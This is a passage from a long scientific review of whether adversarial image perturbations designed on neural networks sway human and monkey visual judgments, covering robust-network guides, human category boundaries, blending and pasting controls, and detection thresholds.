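Evidently people pick up some of the change even at that smallest budget, where Zhou and Firestone doubted that eyes and monitors could resolve it at all. They may do so without noticing anything wrong with the picture. In the detection survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people did poorly at spotting perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255, but recognised most at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The survey used different photographs from the comparison experiments and showed them one at a time, so its figures apply only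 roughly to those experiments. At budgets of 8 and 16, though, participants in the comparison experiments could probably see the perturbations and may have deliberately looked for a resemblance.

### The size of the effect

At a budget of 2, participants in Experiment 4 followed the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network not used to design the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of the same kind of choice. Chance was 50%, so the human effect was 2 percentage points and the network's was 35.3, nearly 18 times as large. The comparison is fair because both faced transferred perturbations.

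Inattention explains little of the difference between people and the network. If people were as sensitive as the network and inattention alone reduced their score to 52%, they would have to guess blindly on about 94% of trials. Each session included eight trials with an obvious answer, such as unperturbed images of a dog and a cat, and in Experiment 4 the session ended if a participant failed two of them. Only about 5% of people who guessed that often would have reached the end.

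Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether the 52% average came from a few images with large effects among many with none. In nearly all conditions, the effects of individual images were consistent with a bell curve. The network's bias only weakly predicted which pairs would sway people most, with rank correlations between network and human bias of 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments. So the networks predict the average direction of the human effect much better than its strength for a particular image.

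Elsayed and colleagues had suspected, from a single cat picture, that the simulated retina and the use of many networks both helped perturbations transfer to people. With a larger sample, Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from the retina.

### Edges and the choice of guide model

Experiment 5 compared two kinds of guide model, convolutional networks and self-attention networks. A convolutional network builds its description of an image from small neighbouring regions, a design partly inspired by the visual cortex. A self-attention network divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. Both kinds had learned from the same photographs and were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

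The team first repeated Experiment 4 with each guide separately. People followed the convolutional perturbations 51.5% of the time and the self-attention perturbations 52.5% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Then 396 people saw the two kinds side by side, both at a budget of 16 and pushing towards the same category, and chose the image that looked more like that category. They chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time.

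Edges may explain this preference. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges than the convolutional ones, often along contours already in the photograph, and people tended weakly to choose the image whose perturbation had more edges (rank correlation 0.16). The self-attention guide was also somewhat more likely to classify an object by its shape when shape and texture conflicted, doing so in 46.9% of cases, against 41.7% for the convolutional guide. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that human vision represents images more like self-attention networks than convolutional ones.

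Experiment 5 is weaker evidence for this conclusion than its large effect makes it seem, because it lacks the reversed question that made Experiment 4 convincing. If one image has clear lines and the other has a diffuse haze, people may choose the one with lines whether they are asked about cats, bottles or birds. The team ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but these don't capture how structured a pattern looks. The repeat of Experiment 4 did control for such a preference, and it found a gap of just one percentage point between the guides.

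### Shared image statistics as an explanation

Veerabadran and colleagues say the effect arises because people and networks are both sensitive to the higher-order statistics of natural images. Low-order statistics include average brightness, contrast and how strongly pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve many pixels at once, as when short edges line up to form the outline of an ear. The researchers argue that anatomical resemblance can't be the main cause, because two very different kinds of network both predict human choices, and the kind less like the visual cortex does at least as well. They point instead to both kinds having learned from photographs of the world that people also see.

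The mirrored and upside-down controls fit this account, because flipping a perturbation preserves its contrast but disrupts how its edges join those in the picture. They fit other accounts equally well. All the networks were trained to sort natural photographs into named objects, so their agreement with people might come from the shared images, the shared task or both. Experimenters could separate these by training networks on the same photographs without labels, or with labels for something other than objects, and testing whether the resulting perturbations still sway people. Training networks on images with the higher-order structure removed would test this account more directly, because the account predicts that the effect would then largely disappear.

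The explanation also does little to account for the strength of the effect. If both systems are "exquisitely sensitive" to the same statistics, as the paper puts it, the gap between 52% and 85.3% needs another cause. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four possible causes but don't test them. People learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes, represent scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections that most image classifiers lack. Reznik and colleagues caution more generally that perturbations can transfer to people even when human and network vision correspond only in part, so transfer does not establish that their category boundaries match.

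### A biased choice and a changed category

Participants in these experiments could still see what the pictures showed, and they made relatively few errors when classifying the perturbed images one at a time, even at a perturbation budget of 16. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants in the paired task typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Whether the perturbations changed what anyone perceived depends on what counts as a change.

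*Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?* (Storrs, 2015) illustrates the general problem with an experiment in which people felt a hidden mask of a smiling face and then called more pictures of faces "sad". The faces may have looked sadder, or people may have changed how sad a face had to look before they called it "sad", and their answers would be the same either way. The perturbation experiments avoid one version of this problem. The mask could have changed people's standards for the whole session, but the perturbations varied unpredictably from image to image, and in Experiment 4 the preferred image depended on the question. A fixed habit of answering can't produce that pattern, so information in the images about the target category must have affected people's decisions.

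It is much less clear what form the information took. A participant may have had a faint impression of a cat, or noticed a line and reasoned that it could be a whisker. Elsayed and Mozer favour a signal too weak for awareness, which is plausible at a budget of 2 and fits the feeling of choosing arbitrarily. Participants could have been influenced in any of these ways without mistaking the omelette for a cat.

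A simple model separates the two kinds of judgment. Let s_cat(x) be the evidence for a cat that image x gives an observer, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each assessment. The probability of choosing x₁ over x₂ as the more cat-like image is

$$P(\text{choose } x_1) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_{\text{cat}}(x_1) - s_{\text{cat}}(x_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

A 52% preference corresponds to a difference in evidence of only 0.07σ. To call x₁ a cat, the observer would need s_cat(x₁) to exceed the evidence for an omelette. Both images share that omelette evidence, so it cancels out of the formula. This cancellation makes the comparison task sensitive, but it also means the task can't measure how far the image is from the category boundary.

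A 52% preference shows that moving a small distance along the perturbation's direction u slightly raises the evidence for the target. It doesn't determine t(x,u), the distance at which people's majority answer changes. Just beyond the tested budget, the evidence might level off, leaving the boundary far away or nonexistent in that direction, or it might climb steeply. The discovery is that directions computed from networks raise the evidence on average. A slight rise in some directions is unsurprising, because an observer whose evidence varies smoothly will find an image a little more cat-like in some directions and a little less in others.

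The single-image task gives better evidence of how far away the category boundary is. People still named most of the images correctly at a budget of 16, so the boundary was usually further away than that in the ensemble's directions. Random noise of the same size would probably have given a similar result, because it is just below the ℓ2 threshold of about 30 for random perturbations in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the supplement to Gaziv and colleagues' study. So at a budget of 16, there is little sign that the ensemble's directions were better than random ones at changing the category people reported, though they were better at swaying a comparison.

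Photographs already near the boundary between two categories are an exception, since a bias of even two percentage points could change which category most people choose. Elsayed and colleagues give an informal example of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. A perturbation with a budget of 8 made it look more like a dog, even on long inspection. For clear photographs, Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people may inevitably have adversarial examples, since they sometimes misclassify ordinary images, but that these need not be the ones that fool networks.

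## The view that small changes can make people see something else

The perturbations made with standard networks had an ℓ2 size of up to 28. They swayed people's comparisons by a few percentage points and left most pictures easy to name. Gaziv and colleagues set a slightly higher limit of 30 but used robust networks to design their perturbations, and people then usually reported a different animal. This result supports a third view of human robustness, which is that clear photographs lie fairly close to human category boundaries and earlier experiments missed this because they perturbed images in the wrong directions.

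### Four guide models and nine categories

The guides were four versions of one network, ResNet-50. One was standard, and the other three had gone through adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each guide, the team made disruptive perturbations, which push the network's output away from the correct category and towards any other, and targeted perturbations, which push it towards a category chosen in advance. Each starting photograph received one disruptive perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for every other category on the answer screen. The design used no human data. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among the nine animal categories.

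Disruptive perturbations made at a budget of 30, using the guide network trained at a budget of 3, led people to report a category other than the original about 90% of the time, compared with about 12% for clean photographs. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect.

The 90% figure does not show by itself that people saw something else, because a person who could make out nothing and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would also miss the original category 89% of the time. The targeted perturbations are better evidence, because people chose the prescribed category about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%, and ordinary mistakes would give 1.5% if a 12% error rate were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories.

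An average of 60% could hide large differences between images, but it does guarantee that the majority answer changed for some of them. At least a fifth of the combinations of photograph and target must have drawn more than half of the answers to the target. With fewer, the average would have stayed below 60% even if every one of those successes had been unanimous.

The effect also occurred with other starting images. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same animals from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise, although for some targets the altered noise often did not make a convincing picture of the animal. The team could also target categories outside the original nine, such as koala or octopus, though with lower success rates. To do this, they altered the image to bring the guide's internal response closer to its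 average response to 60 photographs of the new animal. When the team targeted two categories at once, people often divided their answers between them.

Longer viewing did not protect people. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that, in a follow-up at a budget of 20, disruption was about the same at 800 milliseconds as at 200. This counts against the idea that feedback within the visual system corrects such errors given enough time, at least for perturbations of this kind and viewing times under a second.

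People were still more stable than the surrogate, a separately trained copy of the robust guide. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted the surrogate. The gap had been far larger with the standard network.

Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between distant categories "wormholes". The 90% result fits the idea that nearly every photograph has a wormhole nearby, but they take the 60% result to mean that several categories are close to a typical photograph and some are not. They leave open which wormholes everyone shares and which are specific to one observer.

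### Why robust networks produce perturbations that look like objects

Because a perturbation follows the guide's gradient, it reveals what the guide's answer depends on. Standard training rewards any pattern that goes with a label, including faint textures that people make no use of. Suppose a network measures the evidence for "bird" as a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, and that this sum is higher for birds than for other animals by an average gap g. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the sum by

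$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

If ε‖w‖ exceeds g, the attacker can make a typical bird score like a typical non-bird, and the evidence is useless under attack. Adversarial training therefore favours patterns with g/‖w‖ greater than ε, such as outlines and body parts, which take large pixel changes to create or remove. To change the robust network's answer, an attacker has to draw or erase some of these patterns, and people can see the result.

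*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument to explain how two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well yet differ greatly in how well they guide the design of images to control it. The paper models the predicted response as a weighted sum of image features. Natural images vary a great deal in their coarse structure and very little in their finest detail, so a wrong weight on fine detail hardly affects the predictions. But an experimenter who uses the model to design an image changes its features according to their weights, including the wrong ones.

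Suppose a neuron responds only to one coarse pattern, with a weight of 1. The fitted model gets this weight right but adds a spurious weight of 10 on a fine pattern. If the coarse pattern has a variance of 1 across natural images and the fine pattern a variance of 0.0001, the spurious weight adds a prediction error of 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01, which is 1% of the variance in the neuron's response. Few experiments would detect it. But if an experimenter changes an image by one unit in the direction that the model predicts will raise the response most, nearly all of that change goes into the fine pattern. The model predicts that the response will rise by about 10, but it rises by only 0.1.

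Adversarial training would penalise the spurious weight, because an attacker could exploit it too. The theory concerns neurons, but the same reasoning should hold for a network's evidence about a category. The theory does not explain why, for a given budget, the guide trained at 10 disrupted people's reports less than the guide trained at 3. Perhaps training at so large a budget also discards finer features that people rely on.

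### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists had reason to expect something like the human result, because monkey neurons had already proved surprisingly sensitive to small image changes. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway by which primates recognise objects. They modelled these sites with a robust network, designed image perturbations to change each site's response, showed the perturbed images to the monkey, and refitted the network to the recorded responses. They repeated this over six days.

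To compare neurons with network units, they divided each change in response by the site's or unit's normal variation between clean images. Units in a standard ResNet-50 shifted by more than ten times their normal variation, and the IT sites by about a tenth as much. Units in robust networks shifted slightly less than the IT sites. The comparison favours the monkey because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients, while the attacks on the brain relied on an imperfect model.

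The sites responded to perturbations as small as an ℓ2 size of 1. Fifty people who tried to tell such images from the originals were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At a size of about 4, on average, an altered picture from the category that normally produced a site's weakest response could drive the site as strongly as pictures from the category that normally produced its strongest. At 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the strongest category. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like anything from that category.

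Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how perception could seem so stable when its components are not. Perception may be less stable than people assumed, or the brain may correct the errors by combining the responses of many neurons. The human experiment supports the first explanation, but only for much larger changes. The second could still explain the gap between a size of 4, which can overturn the preference of a single site, and 30, which overturns most people's reports.

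Later work from the same laboratory makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the joint activity of about ten IT sites in a chosen direction while leaving it otherwise unchanged. In six experiments on three monkeys, they used a robust network fitted to the sites on one day to design the images for the next. Activity moved an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction across arbitrary targets, about 2.6 times as far as it moved in unintended directions. The network predicted fairly well which directions would be easy, but it overestimated how far the activity would move.

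The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. The team suggests that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to much the same percept, in which case a large neural effect need not change what anyone sees. The experiment did not test this, because the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot. The recordings are therefore good evidence that robust networks find image changes the visual system is sensitive to, but weak evidence about category boundaries.

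Other laboratories have directly compared image changes guided by robust and standard networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to sites in the face-selective regions of two monkeys. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps meant to move a site's response evenly from low to high. The correlation between intended and recorded responses was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. There were only five sites per animal, but the difference was large in both. The robust network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur.

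Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern in a larger comparison with ten networks and five monkeys. Adversarial training helped a vision transformer, a network built on self-attention, as well as a ResNet, so the benefit is not limited to the one architecture used in the human experiment. Wang and colleagues also set out to explain why some networks that fail as guides can still predict which images from a better guide will work. Predicting how people will respond to another network's perturbations is evidently easier than finding those perturbations.

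The evidence about the human brain so far comes from simulation. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people and attacked the fitted models in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*. Perturbations designed on one standard model often failed to affect the others. Those designed on robust models affected other models too and changed the pictures in meaningful ways, but nobody has yet shown the altered pictures to people in a scanner.

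### Making pictures easier to recognise

If robust gradients follow the features people use, changing an image along them towards the correct category should help people recognise it. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *L-WISE* with photographs of 16 kinds of animal, each shown for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions enhanced at an ℓ2 budget of 20. Three ordinary enhancement tools, which adjust properties such as contrast, changed the pixels more but had no significant effect.

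The team then used the method to teach beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of growth in the colon. The beginners started with easy, enhanced images and progressed to harder and unaltered ones. The enhancement budget started at 8 and halved after every block of 16 trials. On a test of unaltered images, they identified the moths with 60% accuracy, compared with 47% for people who had trained on ordinary images. Across the three tasks, their advantage over chance was 33% to 72% larger, and training took 20% to 23% less time.

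Part of this effect came from selecting easy images. Enhancement without selection still brought accuracy on the moths to 58%, so people had learned something from the altered pictures that carried over to normal ones. Talbot and colleagues point out, for example, that the enhancement enlarged the wing spots that distinguish one species. This would be hard to explain if the perturbations merely confused people. However, the enhancements did not have to move any image across a category boundary, and some may have worked by removing distractions. In one picture of an antelope, the buffalo behind it became blurred or almost vanished.

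### Pasting in a different object

A perturbation can change what a picture shows, for example by giving a moth larger wing spots. A perturbation that makes people report a bird may likewise have put a bird in the picture, in which case their report is correct and human vision has not failed.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that a change with a small ℓ2 size can replace the object in a photograph. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of size 22. Random noise of the same sizes leaves both animals clearly visible. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed.

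They define the smallest change that alters the true label as

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

where y is the original label, 𝒪 is the label people would give, and ⊥ stands for an image that nobody can label. With the ℓ2 norm, this is nearly the same quantity as r(x), the distance to the nearest human category boundary, except that it does not count images that have become unrecognisable. The two descriptions differ in what they take for granted. In one, people's answers are behaviour that may go wrong. In the other, they define what is right, and only a network can make a mistake.

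The pineapple and strawberry are illustrations; Tramèr and colleagues measured human labels on handwritten digits. When they altered digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 40% of its range, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit in 88% of cases. When an automatic method made the changes, the figure was 37%. One classifier was proven to keep its answer under changes of this size on 87% of test images. Its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it kept the old answer when the digit had changed.

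Guo and colleagues used this to criticize earlier experiments on primates. Above an ℓ2 budget of 20, they wrote, fooling people is trivial, because one can paste in the target object without any model of vision. They raised this objection to Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with flashed images, whose budget they converted to an ℓ2 size of 48.7. A year later, Lee and DiCarlo, who had both worked on Guo's paper, published the experiment that used a budget of 30. That study mentions pasted objects only as special cases.

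Its best counterevidence is the blending baseline, which shows that the budget alone does not make the task trivial. The team mixed each starting photograph with a randomly chosen photograph of the target category, kept the mixture within the budget, and found that people's choices stayed at the baseline level at every budget up to 30. But blending uses the budget inefficiently. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers only 23% of the way from one to the other, and people mostly see the original with a faint overlay of the second photograph.

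Blending works much better when the pictures are already similar. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to make human faces look like monkey faces and vice versa, and to make noise look like a human face. They limited the changes to ℓ2 sizes of 21 to 43 in a 224 × 224 colour image. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys, trained a classifier to read the category from the neurons' activity, and also asked people to categorise the images. Perturbations designed on 14 standard networks had essentially no effect on people or neurons, even at the largest size.

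Simple blending towards a face of the other kind was the most effective method in two of the three directions. At the largest budget, blending after aligning the faces made the neurons' activity look human for 69% of the monkey faces. Turning human faces into monkey faces was harder. The best methods for that used an image-translation network or a model fitted to monkey neurons, and they succeeded about 20% of the time. Because faces share a layout and Yuan and colleagues blended each one with the closest match among 250 candidates, their largest budget covered about half the distance to the target, rather than a quarter.

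Pasting uses the budget even more efficiently, because it concentrates the whole change in one place. The summed squared change from replacing part of an image is roughly proportional to the area replaced. Replacing an entire photograph with another produces a summed squared change of about 130², or 16,900, while a budget of 30 allows 30², or 900. This is enough to replace about 5% of the picture, which is a square of about 52 by 52 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The new object can be larger if it resembles the old one in brightness and colour.

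So the objection is convincing for a small bird against a plain background. It is less convincing for a dog that fills the frame, because most people would presumably still answer "dog" if a small crab were pasted into one corner. The perturbations from robust networks worked on average across all nine categories, even though nobody had picked convenient photographs. They seem to work by reusing what is already in the picture, so that an existing edge becomes part of a wing. This is more impressive than pasting, but it still changes the content.

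People's tolerance for random noise gives this view less support than it appears to. At an ℓ2 size of 30, random noise raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, so not every change of this size hides the animal. But this does not show that the size is small in the sense that matters to the objection, because the pineapple and the strawberry also fell within the range of noise that people tolerate.

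### What remains in dispute

The reports clearly changed, but researchers disagree about whether the changes expose a weakness in human vision. Gaziv and colleagues introduce them as "bugs" in visual processing, whereas under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, an image is a bird if people consistently label it "bird". The responses can't settle this because participants had to press one of nine buttons. Someone who saw a dog with a beak had to pick one animal, and nobody asked whether the dog was still visible. Asking people to describe the image freely, with unlimited time, would be more informative.

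There is also no fair comparison with pasting. An experimenter could choose the best object, position and size for each photograph, keep the total change to the image within the same limit, and compare people's answers with those for the robust network's perturbations. If pasting did as well, the network's results would be no better evidence of weak points in human vision than pasting's. If pasting failed on most photographs, the objection would apply only to those where it worked.

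Budgets well below 20 would test both views harder, because they leave less room to paste anything in. Success at those budgets depends on the guide, and the robust networks used as guides in the human experiment are unlikely to be the best possible ones, since people still needed twice the perturbation that the surrogate did. In the monkey recordings, the neural effect of perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days of refitting, which suggests that a better guide could make a large difference. Guo and colleagues proposed running the same loop with people's reports in place of neural responses.

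## How far away the human boundary is and in which directions

Any clear photograph is surrounded by a region of image space in which people keep giving the same answer. Wichmann and Geirhos expect this region to be wide in every direction, while Gaziv and colleagues expect it to be wide in most directions and narrow in a few. The weak effects that Veerabadran and colleagues found fit either shape.

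The table gives the main results in one unit, the ℓ2 size of the change in a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1. For experiments that used an ℓ∞ budget, the entry is the largest ℓ2 size the budget allows at this image size.

| Change to the photograph | ℓ2 size | People's answers | Upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 30 | 13.4% errors, against 11.6% for clean photographs | None |
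| Blend with a random photograph of another animal | 30 | No more target answers than for clean photographs | None |
| Perturbation from a standard network | 30 | Almost no change | None |
| Perturbation from several standard networks | Up to 24 | Most images still named correctly | None for clear photographs |
| The same, in brief flashes | Up to 49 | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors | None for clear photographs |
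| Perturbation from a robust network, towards any other category | 30 | About 90% leave the original category | 30, where the most common answer changed |
| Perturbation from a robust network, towards a prescribed category | 30 | About 60% choose that category | 30, for at least a fifth of photographs |
| A different object in place of the original | 19 and 22 | Not measured | 19 and 22, if people name the new object |

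Because a better search might find smaller changes that work, Gaziv and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds.

Some effects begin well below 30. Gaziv and colleagues report that perturbations from their best guide first drew more than 10% of answers to the target at a budget of about 9. This figure is hard to interpret because the scores for two weaker methods, 47 and 196, fall outside the range of 0 to 30 that the paper gives for the same calculation. Even if the figure is correct, an answer chosen 10% of the time is not the most common one, so 9 is not an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

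### What a flat boundary would imply

Suppose that the boundary nearest to a photograph is flat and lies at a distance r, and let w be the direction, scaled to an ℓ2 size of 1, that leads straight to it. A perturbation of size s in direction u moves the image towards the boundary by s(u·w), so it crosses the boundary if s(u·w) is greater than r. In D dimensions, a random direction has only a small component along any particular w, typically about 1/√D. Random noise must therefore reach a size of about

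$$s \approx r\sqrt{D}$$

With √D at about 388 and tolerated noise at about 30, this gives the r of about 0.08 mentioned earlier.

The error rates allow a slightly better estimate. For a random direction, u·w is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√D, so noise of size s crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−r√D/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If r were 0.08 and s were 30, about 16% of the noisy images would cross. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, errors rose by only 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points on each of the two rates. That rise corresponds to an r of about 0.16.

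Both estimates are tiny. Changing about 400 of the 150,528 values by a single 8-bit step produces a perturbation of size 0.08. The smallest change in the table that replaces what a picture shows is more than 100 times larger than either estimate. A flat boundary also implies that random perturbations must be 388 times as large as guided ones to reach it, but no two images are more than 388 apart, so if the nearest boundary were at 30, the ratio could not exceed 13.

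Human boundaries may not be flat on this scale. If the boundary were a sphere centered on the photograph, every direction would reach it at the same distance, and the ratio would be 1. The result from Fawzi and colleagues would not apply to such a boundary.

Random noise may also not move the image towards any other category. Heavy noise hides a dog without making it look more like a bird, and people who can't make out the animal will spread their guesses over all the options. In that case, the noise level at which people start making errors measures how well they see through noise, and 0.08 is at most a lower limit, and only if the boundary is flat.

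The searches may instead have missed much nearer boundaries because the guide networks are imperfect. But to find a boundary at 0.16, a new guide network would have to improve on the known results by a factor of more than 100.

### The spatial frequencies people use

Another possible explanation is that people ignore most of the 150,528 dimensions, which would make √D the wrong multiplier. There is good evidence that they ignore many of them. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which levels of detail people need to recognise objects. They used critical-band masking, adding noise at one level of detail at a time and recording how much it took to spoil recognition.

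Spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image, describes the level of detail. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high ones carry fine texture. The team turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut their contrast to 20%, and added noise of four strengths in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its highest frequency was double its lowest). Fourteen people sorted 1,100 images into 16 categories with no time limit, and 76 networks did the same task. For each band, the team found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and took its width as the width of the observer's channel.

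The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, much like the channel people use to read letters. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves, and an adversarially trained network had the widest. As a result, noise that people can ignore because it is too coarse or too fine still impairs the networks' performance.

People tolerate random noise so well partly because most of it falls outside the frequencies where noise most disrupts recognition. Human recognition is typically most sensitive to noise at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. That band contains about 7,400 of the 50,176 independent patterns in a grey 224 × 224 image, or 15%. If noise with an ℓ2 size of 30 is spread evenly across all the patterns, the part within the band has an ℓ2 size of only about 11.5.

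But a narrow channel can't reconcile the flat boundary with the data. Random noise still has a component of about s/√D along w, however many other dimensions people ignore, so the estimate of r stays at 0.08. If people do rely on a narrow channel, noise confined to it should disrupt them at roughly 40% of the size at which evenly spread noise does. Gaziv and colleagues could test this with their nine-way task.

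Among versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the amount of adversarial training, Subramanian and colleagues found that the more robust networks had wider spatial-frequency channels. This counts against their suggestion that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Adversarial training evidently produces stability in a different way from human vision, at least as far as spatial frequency is concerned. A narrow channel also can't be a complete defence, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation inside it.

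### Detecting a change and changing category

People can see many changes that don't affect the category they report, such as heavy grain over a photograph of a dog. Changes they can't see affect the reported category in far fewer cases, which gives a way to set a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

Suppose that people call a photograph "dog" with probability p and its perturbed version "dog" with probability q. Someone who has to tell the two images apart could follow the rule "if it looks like a dog, it's the original" and would be right with probability (1 + p − q)/2. If A is the best accuracy that an observer could reach in telling them apart, then

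$$p - q \le 2A - 1$$

A change that cuts the share of people who name a photograph correctly from 88% to 50% must therefore be visible enough for an observer to spot it at least 69% of the time. When Guo and colleagues tested changes of size 1, people told the changed images from the originals with 51% accuracy. If that was the best they could do, such changes could alter how often they chose a given category by at most two percentage points. This is very hard to reconcile with a boundary at 0.08, unless some directions are far more visible than the ones Guo and colleagues tried.

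The least secure assumption is that participants use everything their visual system picks up. In the paired comparisons, perturbations swayed people who felt they were choosing arbitrarily, so a detection task that relies on what people consciously notice may underestimate A.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, designed perturbations that make commercial vision-language models describe the wrong picture. They then showed people 25 perturbed and 25 clean images and asked which were perturbed. People identified 42% of the perturbed images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 27.4% with a budget of 8/255.

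These rates make the perturbations seem harder to see than they were, because the participants were reluctant to call anything perturbed and wrongly flagged only 2% of clean images in the first case and 6.9% in the second. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from reluctance by comparing how often people flag perturbed and clean images. Under its usual assumptions, an equally sensitive observer with no reluctance would have been right about 82% of the time at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255. The participants also never saw the originals alongside, which would have made the task easier. Nobody asked them what the pictures showed, so the study doesn't measure whether the perturbations changed the category people saw.

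Other detection figures are just as specific to their task. McNeal and Ratan Murty used pilot data to place the threshold for noticing noise above an ℓ2 size of 5. In the survey with bird photographs, people recognised most perturbations at 4/255, which have an ℓ2 size of at most 6.1 in a 224 × 224 image. How visible a change of this size is evidently depends a good deal on its pattern or on the question people are asked.

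### Mapping sensitivity around one image

Detection thresholds could give a lower limit on the distance to the boundary if experimenters knew which direction of image change is most visible. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for predicting that direction.

They start from a model of vision that turns an image x into a set of responses f(x) with some random noise added. A change to the image is detectable if it moves the responses by more than the noise does. The Fisher information matrix J summarises this for all small changes at once. When the noise is equal and independent in every response, J is the product of two copies of the matrix of derivatives of f:

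$$J(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad T(u;x) \ge \beta\sqrt{u^{\top} J(x)^{-1} u}$$

Here T(u;x) is the smallest change in direction u that an observer can reliably detect, and β depends on the amount of noise. If thresholds reach this limit, the model predicts the threshold in every direction. The undetectable changes then form a region around the image that extends farther in some directions than in others.

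This approach is manageable in colour vision, where *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses it to derive ellipsoids of indistinguishable colours. An ellipsoid in three dimensions takes six numbers to specify, but one in the pixel space of a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 11 billion, far too many to measure directly.

Berardino and colleagues therefore tested only the two extremes, which they call eigen-distortions. The model predicts that a distortion is most visible in the direction where J has its largest eigenvalue and least visible where J has its smallest. People saw a photograph and a distorted version of it for one second each, then chose the more distorted one. After 120 trials per distortion, the team estimated the size at which each person was right 75% of the time. A good model should produce one distortion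 that people notice at a very small size and another that they miss until it is large.

Ten people took part in the tests of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Its early layers predicted human sensitivity to distortions moderately well, but its deeper layers did worse. People could often easily see distortions that barely changed the responses of the deeper layers. A network may still name objects correctly without the information those layers discard, which also suggests that detection and categorisation draw on different parts of what people see.

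The method yields two thresholds per model, so the number of measurements grows with the number of models. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, reduced it to two for any number of models. If d_n(u) is the sensitivity of model n to a small change u, they look for the pair of changes u and v that maximises

$$\operatorname{Var}_n\left[\log\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}\right]$$

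These principal distortions are the two changes for which the models' predictions of relative visibility differ most. An experimenter can measure human thresholds for both, discard the models that fit badly, and compute a new pair for those that remain. If each round eliminated half the models, comparing 64 models would take about 12 distortions instead of 128 eigen-distortions.

Feather and colleagues applied the method to networks and found that adversarial training had a large effect. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust ones were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges. Training on images with misleading textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, had no comparable effect, and the principal distortions still separated those networks by architecture. This suggests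 that a preference for shape is a poor guide to local sensitivity, which weakens Wichmann and Geirhos's argument from shape to stability. Feather and colleagues have not yet measured human thresholds for any of these distortions, so they can't say which networks come closest to people.

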